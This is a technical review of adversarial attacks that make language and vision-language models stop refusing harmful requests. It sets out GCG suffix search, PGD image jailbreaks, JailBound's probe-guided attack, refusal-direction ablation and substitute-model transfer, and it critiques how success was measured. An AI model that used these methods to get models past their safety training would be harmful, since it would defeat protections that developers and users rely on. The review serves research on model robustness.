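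In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built a search on this idea to find out what a language model had already learned, rather than to attack it. They looked for extra words that would make the model answer fill-in-the-blank questions correctly. At each step they picked one position, used the gradient to list the k most promising tokens for it, tested each by running the model forward once, and kept the best. With the prompts they found, the model RoBERTa judged whether film reviews were positive with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. The best prompt added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to each review.

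Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, adapted the method to attack chat models. Their greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) optimises a suffix, a short run of tokens added after the user's text:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient at every position of the suffix.
2. List the most promising replacement tokens for each position.
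3. Draw a random batch of single swaps from all the lists.
4. Run the model forward on each altered suffix to get its true loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss, and repeat.

The fourth step takes almost all the computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the original settings as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 forward passes to optimise 20 tokens. Even so, each step tests less than 0.1% of the roughly 640,000 possible single-token swaps (20 positions × 32,000 tokens).

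GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in the third step, where it draws swaps from all positions instead of fixing one in advance. That turned out to matter a great deal. Zou and colleagues tried to make two open models output particular strings of objectionable text, word for word, and gave both methods the same number of forward passes:

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |
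| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% |

At some positions, probably, no single swap helps much, and AutoPrompt wastes a whole step whenever it picks one of them.

### Mixtures of words

GBDA and PEZ avoid swapping tokens by optimizing a continuous version of the text. In GBDA, each position holds a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights. The method adds random noise that pushes each mixture towards a single token, so that choosing the final tokens weakens the attack as little as possible. PEZ adjusts vectors that don't have to match real tokens, but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens.

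These methods can fail when the attacker converts the mixture back into a single word. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from the point (1, 1). An equal mixture of the words at (0, 1) and (2, 1) is at that point, so its loss is 0. Either word alone has a loss of 1, which is no better than the loss of the word the attacker started with.

Zou and colleagues' comparison put the relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, at a disadvantage. They worked on 16 texts at once for 500 steps, which by a rough count is about a tenth of the computing that GCG used. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design new attacks, ran 33 existing methods on an equal computing budget, and the strongest was still a descendant of GCG.

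### Why the estimate is often wrong

An FGSM step changes each pixel by a few hundredths of its range, where a linear estimate is usually decent, but a token swap jumps to a different embedding. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a resulting bias in the ranking. The estimated change grows with the length of the jump, so the ranking favours distant words, for which the estimate is least reliable. If a fourth word is added to the example at (5, 4), its estimated change is −2, so it ranks above the word at (0, 1), at −1.5. But the jump to the fourth word is four times as long and points 72 degrees away from the steepest downhill direction, compared with 18 degrees for the other word.

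In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how good the gradient's estimate is on a harmless task: finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Google's small Gemma 2 model. They took partly optimised prompts, tried swaps from among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and recorded which swaps helped. Within that group, a higher rank barely raised the chance that a swap helped, though the largest improvements clustered near the top. The gradient also ranked many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, near the bottom of the whole vocabulary.

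When the task was to activate a single feature, GCG beat a gradient-free search on only 56.4% of the 486 features tested. White-box access therefore helped little here, but the runs were short, and producing a chosen sentence is a different task.

The gradient is best understood as a filter for candidate swaps, whose errors the forward passes then correct. *GlitchMiner* (2024) explains the large batches in AutoPrompt and GCG as compensation for inaccurate gradient predictions. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a learned estimate of the gradient. The estimate needn't be exact, since the attack still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep. At Zou and colleagues' settings, however, the backward pass takes less than 1% of the computation, so skipping it would save little.

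GCG can also get stuck. It changes one token at a time and keeps the best result, so it struggles to find pairs of changes that only help together. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated runs from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Zou and colleagues' results also suggest that GCG gets stuck. On Llama-2, suffixes optimised for a single request that the model should refuse worked 56% of the time. One suffix optimised for 25 such requests together worked on 88% of them, and on 84% of 100 new ones. Unless the requests in the single-request test were much harder, many of those runs must have failed even though a working suffix existed.

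### Text and images compared

In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues had tested whether text attacks were strong enough to reveal anything about a model's safety. They used GBDA and ARCA, a swap-based search that builds on HotFlip, and tried to make three language models output one to three tokens of toxic text. The attacker could add 30 tokens, either before or after an ordinary question:

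| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna was the only one of the three models whose developers had trained it to avoid such output. Its low figures could mean that the training worked, or that the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would have succeeded.

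To find out whether the attacks were too weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They put huge numbers of token sequences before text from Wikipedia and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", GPT-2 nearly always produces "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it is likely to produce a closing bracket. They selected rare continuations like this, which appeared for about one sequence in a million, and tested whether each attack could find any sequence that produced the same token. Brute force had already found at least one, so any failure meant that the attack had missed a solution.

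ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The test used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. But GPT-2 was the easiest of the three models to attack, so the low success rates on Vicuna were not evidence that Vicuna was robust.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked images, using PGD with up to 500 steps and no effective limit on the perturbation. The attack made LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter produce the chosen toxic text every time. The changes were small, with an average L₂ norm of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. These averages are three to five times larger for the other models than for LLaVA, although Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable.

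The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the text attacker had 30 tokens while the image attacker could alter a whole picture with no real limit on the changes. That difference is part of the finding, because it reflects what each kind of input allows. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. A limit of 8/255 on changes to a LLaVA-1.5 photograph allows up to 17 settings for each of 338,688 colour values, and the number of possible pictures has about 417,000 digits. The pictures are also much easier to search, because neighbouring ones have nearly the same loss. An image attack with 500 gradients takes roughly as much compute as 1,500 forward passes, compared with GCG's 256,000, although each pass is longer when the input includes an image.

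An attacker can copy adversarial text exactly, while a perturbed image may change when copied. Text also works on models that don't accept images. However, the strings that GCG finds are usually gibberish, so a person notices them at once and a filter for improbable text can catch them. Some token sequences also can't be reproduced by typing them as text, because the tokenizer splits that text into different tokens.

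Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed against models trained to avoid harmful output. They reasoned that adversarial images reach the language model as vectors, so some inputs could already produce harmful output, and that known text attacks had been shown to miss adversarial prompts that existed. Within weeks, Zou and colleagues used GCG to confirm the conjecture for Vicuna and Llama-2, and found that some suffixes also worked on closed models.

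### Text attacks since 2023

Later results with GCG have been uneven. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran it on three open models with requests that the models should refuse:

| Model | No refusal phrase in the reply | Harmful reply, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
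| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% |

The first column shows how much a lenient definition of success can inflate the rate. It counts many harmless replies as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

The data can't establish Tan and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are harder to attack because their loss is more irregular. The three models come from different developers who trained them differently, and GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers. The attack also used only about 20,000 forward passes per run, less than a tenth of what Zou and colleagues used. The 4.0% rate may therefore reflect a search that stopped early, as Vicuna's low rates did in 2023.

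In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called gradient attacks on text "still unreliable". They noted that gradient methods need little compute and break image classifiers' defences far better than any person can, but that skilled people still regularly outperform automated attacks on language models. For testing defences, they generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, such as having another model propose and revise prompts. Even so, their own gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one defence that relies on a protective prompt.

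*Claudini* suggests that at least part of the unreliability came from poor search algorithms. Its agents, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, could read the code and results of the 33 existing methods, write a new one, test it and try again. In the harmless task used for testing, an attack had to find a 15-token input that, with no other text, made a model output 10 tokens drawn at random. Random targets have no meaning for an attack to exploit, so the task measures only how well the algorithm searches.

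The best existing method, after automatic tuning of its settings, reached a loss of 1.41. The agent's sixth design beat that, and its eighty-second reduced the loss to about a tenth of that value. If the loss is the sum over all ten tokens, as the paper defines it, the probability of the whole sequence rose from about 24% to 87%. The new algorithms also did better on new targets and on models the agent had not used. Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning known techniques, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck. When the agent started with only GCG, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full library.

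The best new algorithm also beat the older ones in a more realistic test, on a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it to ignore instructions hidden in documents. It made the model write a chosen harmless word in every case, while the best older algorithm succeeded in 82% of cases. GCG's failures in 2023 to 2025 are therefore poor evidence that a model is safe from text attacks. But these results come from open models with full access to the weights, and the search still needs far more computation than an image attack.

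### Changing the image and the text together

An attacker may be able to alter both the image and the question. Dai and colleagues write this as a single optimisation over an image perturbation and a text perturbation, each with its own budget. In practice the two need different methods, PGD for the pixels and some kind of word search for the text. If the two perturbations are found separately and then used together, they can be weaker than the image perturbation alone.

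Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, explain this with geometry. They studied models such as ALBEF, which merges a picture and a sentence into one combined vector. Each perturbation shifts that vector in some direction. If the shifts simply add, with lengths a and b and an angle β between them, the total shift has length

√(a² + b² + 2ab · cos β)

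Suppose the image shifts the vector by 3 and a changed word shifts it by 1. If the angle between the two shifts is 60 degrees, the combined shift is 3.6, but at 120 degrees it is 2.6, less than the image's shift alone. Beyond about 100 degrees, the changed word weakens the attack. Zhang, Yi and Sang found that the angles between separately found perturbations ranged from 0 to 180 degrees.

Their method, Co-Attack, changes the text first, because text is harder to optimise, then fits the image to it. Writing m for the combined vector, t for the original text, t′ for the altered text and D for a measure of difference, the image step is

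maximise over δ: D(m(X + δ, t′), m(X, t′)) + α · D(m(X + δ, t′), m(X, t))

The first term makes the image perturbation effective alongside the new text. The second pushes the altered pair away from the original pair, so it favors shifts that reinforce each other. With this method, most of the angles were below 90 degrees.

CLIP needs the opposite arrangement because it compares separate vectors for the image and the text. If both vectors move in the same direction, they stay close together and CLIP still matches the image with the text. For CLIP, Co-Attack therefore pushes the image vector away from both its original position and the altered text's vector.

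The attacks changed one word and moved each pixel value by at most 2/255. One test asked whether a picture supports a sentence, and the other asked the model to find the right caption for a photograph:

| Test | Model | Image only | Both, found separately | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture supports sentence | ALBEF | 77.3% | 70.6% | 79.3% |
| Picture supports sentence | TCL | 72.5% | 66.5% | 76.4% |
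| Find the caption | ALBEF | 66.1% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| Find the caption | CLIP | 56.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |

Perturbing the image and text separately did worse than perturbing the image alone in the first test, but clearly better on CLIP in the second, so the two perturbations can conflict but don't always. Coordinating them doesn't always help. On a larger set of photographs, Co-Attack fooled ALBEF slightly less often than separate perturbations did, at 58.8% compared with 60.5%.

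The text step in Co-Attack doesn't use gradients. It takes replacement words from another language model and keeps the one that shifts the vector furthest. Most of the success on the attacked model comes from the image. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) measured the parts separately on ALBEF and found success rates of 9.2% for the text, 75.5% for the image and 77.2% for both. When the same inputs were given to CLIP, the text succeeded more often than the image, at 21.0% against 7.2%. This is probably because a changed word has a similar effect on both models, while the pixel pattern is fitted to ALBEF's weights. *VLATTACK* (2023) alternates between changing the image and the text instead of settling the text first. Other researchers have since used joint attacks to stop chat models from refusing.

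Gradients can also conflict when the attacker changes only the image. To make a model recognise something described in words, many attacks generate a picture from the description and move the altered photograph's vector towards the picture's vector. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* that the gradient towards the generated picture often opposes the gradient towards the description, because the picture contains details that the description doesn't mention. Their method removes the opposing part. If the text gradient is (1, 0) and the image gradient is (−1, 2), it drops the −1 and keeps (0, 2). This raised the success rate on GPT-4o, whose internals the attacker could not access, by up to 14% over earlier methods, to 96%.

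## The internal boundary between refusing and answering

Vision-language models learn to refuse mostly from text. Developers typically start from a language model that already declines harmful written requests. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use Vicuna, whose weights stay frozen while developers train only the layers that connect it to the vision encoder. Vicuna's refusal training therefore included no vectors derived from images, so an altered image can produce internal states that the training did not cover.

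*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) cites several studies that fit this account. Some found that vision-language models comply with harmful requests more readily than the language models they were built from. Others found that the projection places image vectors outside the region where the language model's refusal mechanism activates.

Even a blank image can make a model more or less likely to refuse. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The picture clearly changed the tendency to refuse in 17 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful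 requests as plain text but only 29.3% with the picture. Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank picture in most settings. A fair test of a jailbreak image therefore compares it with an ordinary image, because a comparison with text alone can include an effect that any picture would have.

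### One image, many requests

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made that comparison. They wanted a single image that would work with any harmful request. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole, and used 5,000 steps of PGD to find an image that made MiniGPT-4 likely to write them with no question attached:

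minimise over X′: −[ log p(y₁ | X′) + … + log p(y₆₆ | X′) ]

They then paired the image with 40 harmful requests, drew ten answers to each, and judged by hand whether the model had produced what the request asked for:

| Input added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial image, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
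| Adversarial image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences cover the subjects of the first and last columns, but the image also worked for requests about disinformation and violence. The percentages are consistent with 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests per column, so the last column probably rests on only three requests. With those counts, the overall success rate was about 40% with an ordinary image, 67% with a limit of 16/255 and 82% with no limit. MiniGPT-4 was a fairly easy target, since it complied with about two in five harmful requests without an attack.

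Qi and colleagues explain the wide effect by comparing their attack to prompt tuning, in which a developer leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains only part of its input. Prompt tuning can adapt a model about as well as retraining it. On this view, the image acts like a small amount of harmful retraining, and the model generalises from it as it would from other training examples.

The adversarial text had 32 tokens, the same length as the image in MiniGPT-4, and took about 12 times as much computation. It still did much worse than the image overall, and on violence it did worse than no attack. But Qi and colleagues searched for the text with AutoPrompt, which GCG soon beat by a wide margin, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of images.

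They also attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, a language model that its developers had trained much more heavily to refuse. The model continued 1,225 openings chosen to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored the results. An image built on LLaVA itself raised the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3%, while an image built on MiniGPT-4 raised it only to 17.9%. Images built on MiniGPT-4 worked better on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model. There the share reached 57.5%, close to the 61.3% for an image built on InstructBLIP itself. These are the best results from four images per pair of models, so a typical image would do somewhat worse.

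### Making the model comply

An attack can make a model write toxic text without making it comply with the request. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) reproduced this attack in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, and the image often made MiniGPT-4 write hateful text that ignored the request. They also tried an image that made the model start by agreeing to the request. That worked more often, but the model sometimes agreed and then wrote something harmless.

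The attack by Wang, Ji and colleagues pursues both goals. It first builds an image as Qi and colleagues did, then adjusts the image together with a short text suffix so that the model begins by agreeing. On 100 new requests, judged by hand, MiniGPT-4 complied with 37% without an attack, 50% with a suffix alone, 64% with the image from Qi and colleagues, 83% with an image built to make it agree, and 96% with the joint attack. An image that combined both goals reached 89% without any suffix, so most of the joint attack's effect came from the image. Wang, Ji and colleagues concede that the attack transfers poorly to other models, which they attribute partly to the near-gibberish suffix.

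In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) tried to make such images less conspicuous by replacing the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the change, as Carlini and Wagner had done for classifiers. On BLIP-2, toxic continuations rose from 33.7% to 69.2%, compared with 64.0% for the best fixed-budget attack. On MiniGPT-4, they rose from 28.0% to 66.4%. On both of the study's measures of visual similarity, the image differed more from the original than one altered with a budget of 16/255, which is already visible. These measurements don't support Zimmerman's (2026) description of the changes as "microscopic" in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, a university news article. The main test measured toxicity, so it provides little evidence of how often the model answered a request it would otherwise have refused.

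### A probe and its normal direction

These attacks all choose a target text and make the model more likely to produce it, although many other answers would also count as a successful jailbreak. An attacker with the weights can instead look inside the model for the boundary between requests it refuses and requests it answers, then change the input so that it falls on the answering side.

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states. At each layer, the model represents each token as a hidden state, h, a list of several thousand numbers. A researcher runs many requests through the model, records a hidden state for each, labels the requests safe or unsafe, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b:

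P(unsafe) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The model does not change. The probe's boundary is the flat surface where w · h + b = 0 and the estimated probability is one half. The shortest path across it is along the normal direction, v = w/‖w‖, as with a linear image classifier.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the probe had w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and b = −1. A request with h = (2, 1.5) would score 1.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.4, so the probe's probability of "unsafe" is 80%. Moving the state by 1.4 against v takes it to (1.16, 0.38), which is on the boundary. Moving it another 1.4 takes it to (0.32, −0.74), where the probability is 20%.

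Someone who can edit hidden states could make this move directly. Someone who controls only the input must find pixels and words that produce it. The chain rule gives the rate at which each pixel value moves the state along the normal:

∂(v · h)/∂X = v · ∂h/∂X

The attacker can then pick a target point beyond the boundary and reduce the squared distance to it:

‖ h(X + δ, t′) − (h(X, t) − d · v) ‖²

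Here t is the original text, t′ the altered text, and d the distance from the original state to the chosen point. The target is now a position inside the model, so the attacker doesn't have to choose any words for the answer.

### JailBound

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) based their *JailBound* attack on this geometry. They fitted a separate probe to each layer where the model combines image and text (28 layers in Qwen2.5-VL). They then alternately changed the image, by at most 8/255, and a text suffix to move the states at all these layers across their boundaries. Two further objectives keep the movement parallel to the normal and the input close to the original.

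The paper's formulas appear to contain a sign error. The target point lies in the direction opposite the normal, but the formula for parallel movement rewards moving along the normal. The code presumably used matching signs, because dropping either goal lowered the success rate. It fell from 91.4% to 82.7% without the target point and to 85.8% without the parallel movement.

The test requests came from MM-SafetyBench, a public benchmark of 1,719 pairs of unsafe images and malicious requests in 13 categories. Over all categories, the success rates were:

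| What the attacker altered | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.11% | 30.72% | 57.70% |
| Text only | 80.43% | 66.21% | 82.13% |
| Image only | 82.04% | 54.81% | 73.96% |
| Both, found separately | 88.25% | 80.42% | 91.40% |
| Both, found together | 94.38% | 91.40% | 97.19% |

The attack's gains differed widely between models, although the three figures in the last row are similar. Llama-3.2 already gave a "successful" answer to 73% of the requests, so the attack added only 21 percentage points, compared with 61 on Qwen2.5-VL. Coordinating the image and text changes added 6 to 11 points compared with finding them separately. The comparison doesn't include a random suffix or random pixel noise. Some of the gain from altering one input may be unrelated to the boundary, since even a blank picture can shift refusal substantially.

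Models rarely refused requests in some categories to begin with. Llama-3.2 answered 89.7% of requests for financial advice without the attack and 95.7% under it. The share of requests about illegal activity that Qwen2.5-VL answered rose from 2.9% to 82.4%, which is far better evidence that the attack overcame refusals.

Song and colleagues count an answer as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The same kind of measure inflated the success rates in Tan and colleagues' tests of GCG. It can also undercount successes, since "however" is on the list and a harmful answer containing it counts as a failure. Song and colleagues also rated how useful the answers were, from 0 for a refusal to 5 for an answer that fully does the job, and report an average of 4.67. That suggests most successes had real content. But if the 8.6% of answers that failed were all refusals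 scoring 0, the average over all answers could be at most 4.57. Either the reported average excludes the failures, or some of the failures were useful answers that contained a listed phrase.

They also tried their altered inputs on three closed models, and compared them with the two earlier attacks:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.85% | 18.75% | 20.48% |
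| Qi and colleagues | 28.45% | 37.98% | 24.46% |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | 50.77% | 51.79% | 35.89% |
| JailBound | 75.24% | 70.06% | 56.55% |

The attack therefore added 43, 51 and 36 points. Results varied widely between categories, most of all for Claude. Its rate for illegal activity was 1.0% with or without the attack, and its rate for hate speech rose only from 0.6% to 6.1%. Its average is high mainly because of categories such as financial advice, where Claude answered 81.4% of requests without the attack and 94.0% with it. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and jailbreaks have often transferred less well in larger tests.

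### What the probe may have learned

Song and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the model has an internal safety boundary and that the attack crosses it. They report that the probes identified it with 100% accuracy at every layer, but they say in their appendix that the probes at the earliest layers did poorly.

Perfect accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 4,096 numbers, so a flat boundary can perfectly separate up to 4,097 points, whatever their labels, unless the points line up in special ways. The whole benchmark has only 1,719 entries. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only on requests it has not seen, preferably from a different source. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious requests to language models this way. It found that accuracy was above 98% on requests like those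 in the training set but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on others, apparently because the probes had learned superficial patterns.

A perfect probe could also be tracking the topic. Song and colleagues describe the labels as the model's own verdicts, but they trained the probes on a benchmark in which, by their description, every request is malicious. If the labels follow the benchmark, a perfect probe puts all these requests on the unsafe side. Llama-3.2 answered 73% of them, so being on the unsafe side doesn't guarantee refusal. If the labels instead record what the model refused, the boundary is closer to the one an attacker wants, but the probe could still be tracking topic. Without an attack, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate was 61% for financial advice and 3% for illegal activity, so a probe could predict its refusals quite well just by distinguishing those two topics.

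A probe can classify every training request correctly without using the feature that determines refusal. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for requests about crime and 0 for requests about cooking, and the model refuses whenever the second number is above 1. In the training set, the crime requests are all at (1, 2) and the cooking requests at (0, 0). A probe that uses only the first number separates the refused requests from the answered ones perfectly. Moving a crime request along the probe's normal to (0, 2) takes it well past the probe's boundary, but the model still refuses because the second number is still 2.

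JailBound's high success rates do not rule this out. The attack changes pixels and words, which also affects the rest of the model, so it could move a state across the probe's boundary but cause the model to answer by some other route. The attack succeeded more often with all 28 probes (91.4%) than with the last ten (88.2%) or only the last one (82.8%). This could mean that the boundary exists at many layers, or that more probes give the search more ways to disturb the model.

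### Directions that control refusal

Research on language models has gone further towards separating cause from correlation, because it edits the hidden states directly. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

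r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

They did this at every layer and at several token positions, which gave many candidate directions. They then chose the one that worked best in two tests. Removing it from the hidden states had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones:

remove: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

add: h′ = h + r

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. A direction that merely tracked the topic would fail these tests. The chosen directions passed on new requests in all 13 models. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

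Editing the weights to remove the direction permanently raised the success rate on a standard set of 159 harmful requests from 7.0% to 79.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 8.5% to 78.0% for the largest Qwen model. For the smallest Llama-2 model, the rate reached 79.9% without the developer's standard safety instructions before each request, but only 22.6% with them. Scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed. This attack requires the attacker to run their own copy of the model, whereas JailBound changes the input and does not modify the model.

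Arditi and colleagues also found a link between the two kinds of attack. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests had a large component along the refusal direction, even with a random suffix added. An optimised jailbreak suffix reduced that component to about the level of harmless requests, and the parts of the model that normally attend to the request attended to the suffix instead. This is consistent with input attacks working by moving the model's internal state across a refusal boundary, although the analysis covers only one model and one suffix. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

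Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments in which Zhao's group found a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction slightly later in the input. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A probe trained on safe and unsafe requests could easily find the harmfulness direction, and crossing the probe's boundary would not necessarily change whether the model refuses.

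There may also be more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger's group, whose work is also summarised in *Minionese*, found cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and reports that their directions differ. Steering along any of them nevertheless produced much the same trade-off, with fewer harmful requests wrongly answered but more harmless ones refused. Many different boundaries could therefore guide an attack about equally well, and success with one would not show that the model uses that one.

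The most direct evidence on vision-language models counts against relying on probes to find this boundary. Lee and colleagues studied requests that combine a harmless image and harmless text into something dangerous, such as a photograph of a fire and a question about where to warm one's hands. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL to handle such pairs safely, then used nine standard methods to find directions that distinguish them from harmless pairs. A logistic probe, the type used in JailBound, separated the two sets perfectly. However, removing its direction lowered the share of safe answers from 76.2% by only 7.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 10.5 points. Removing the directions found by three other methods lowered the share by 26 to 45 points, but the model's text was then coherent only 54% of the time in the best case and mostly incoherent in the other two.

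This experiment only approximates JailBound's method, which aims for a point beyond the boundary. Removing a direction sets w · h to zero, which leaves the probe's score at b, so the state ends up on the safe side only if b is negative. The requests also differ, since most harmful requests are harmful even without the picture. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can detect danger perfectly in a vision-language model while its direction has almost no effect on how the model responds.

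### An experiment that would settle it

To show that a probe's boundary causes refusal, researchers would first need requests matched in topic and style and labeled by whether the model refused or answered. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does part of this by computing a direction from the difference between prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, then testing that direction by adding and removing it. A stricter version would pair each refused request with an answered one on the same subject and in similar words, then test the probe on subjects that weren't in its training data.

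The next step is to keep the image and text fixed and move only the hidden state along v, by a range of distances. If the boundary affects whether the model refuses, refusals should drop around the distance at which each request crosses it, and requests that start further away should have to move further. Moving harmless requests the other way should make the model refuse them. Moving the same distance in random directions should have neither effect. The answers should also stay coherent, because otherwise a drop in refusals could just mean that the model is writing nonsense.

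None of this would prove that JailBound itself works by crossing the boundary. For that, researchers could run the attack and then restore only the component that it changed along the normal:

h′ = h_attack + (v · (h_original − h_attack)) v

If the model went back to refusing, the crossing was necessary for the attack. If it still answered, the attack had another route.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues similarly tested how a blank image affects refusals in Qwen3-VL-8B. They measured the average change that the image makes to the hidden state at the last input token in one layer. Adding that change to 100 harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from the same requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The change at that one position and layer accounted for about half of the image's effect. They could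 not test this on harmful requests, because the model refused 97 of 100 with or without the image.

In a separate test on five models, Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured a refusal direction at the same position. In three models, the blank image moved the state toward refusal if it increased refusals and away from refusal if it reduced them. In Kimi-VL and one version of LLaVA-1.5, the image changed refusals by 15 to 19 points but hardly moved the state along that direction. An attack aimed at the boundary between refusing and answering might therefore have little effect on those two models.

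## Attacks built on a substitute model

An attacker without access to the target model's weights can attack a similar open model instead, hoping the result works on both. They run PGD or a related search on this substitute until the altered image works, then upload the image to the closed target. The search sends no queries to the target, so the target's developer doesn't see the failed attempts made along the way.

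### Why an image can carry over

The substitute and the target may share a component. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have different language models and connectors, but both use CLIP's encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues found that images built to spoil one model's captions also spoiled the other's, in both directions. The attack stopped working when they gave the target a hardened encoder. This second result is weaker evidence that the shared encoder explains the transfer, because a hardened encoder resists attacks from any source.

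Models with separately trained encoders can still learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that faint patterns in photographs predict what the photographs show. If so, networks trained on similar photographs should pick up many of the same patterns. To look for this overlap, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, gave 1,000 pictures to CLIP encoders and to the encoders of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and measured how closely the encoders matched in which pictures they placed near each other. A large CLIP encoder and InternVL-3.5 matched most closely in layers shortly before the last. Nie and colleagues caution that such a match does not guarantee that an attack will transfer.

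### Overfitting to the substitute

Transfer fails when the perturbation fits the substitute's decision boundary too closely. For two linear models, the loss depends only on the angle between their gradients. Let u and v be the directions of the substitute's and the target's gradients, each scaled to length 1. A white-box attacker would move the image along v. An attacker who has only the substitute moves it along u, and achieves this share of the white-box effect on the target:

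u · v = cos θ

If the gradients are at right angles, the image can cross the substitute's boundary without getting any closer to the target's.

Averaging over several substitutes helps if the models have something in common. Suppose each model's gradient direction has a part of length c that all the models share, and a private part at right angles to everything else. The cosine between any two models is then c². When the attacker averages the gradients of n substitutes, the shared part stays intact while the private parts partly cancel. On a model outside the group, the attacker achieves this share of the white-box effect:

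c² / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

With c² = 0.1, an attack built on one substitute has 10% of the white-box effect. Using eight substitutes raises this to 22%, and adding more brings it closer to a limit of 32%. Even 10% is about 58 times the typical effect of random noise on a picture with 338,688 values. If the target shares nothing with the substitutes, c is zero and adding more substitutes does not help.

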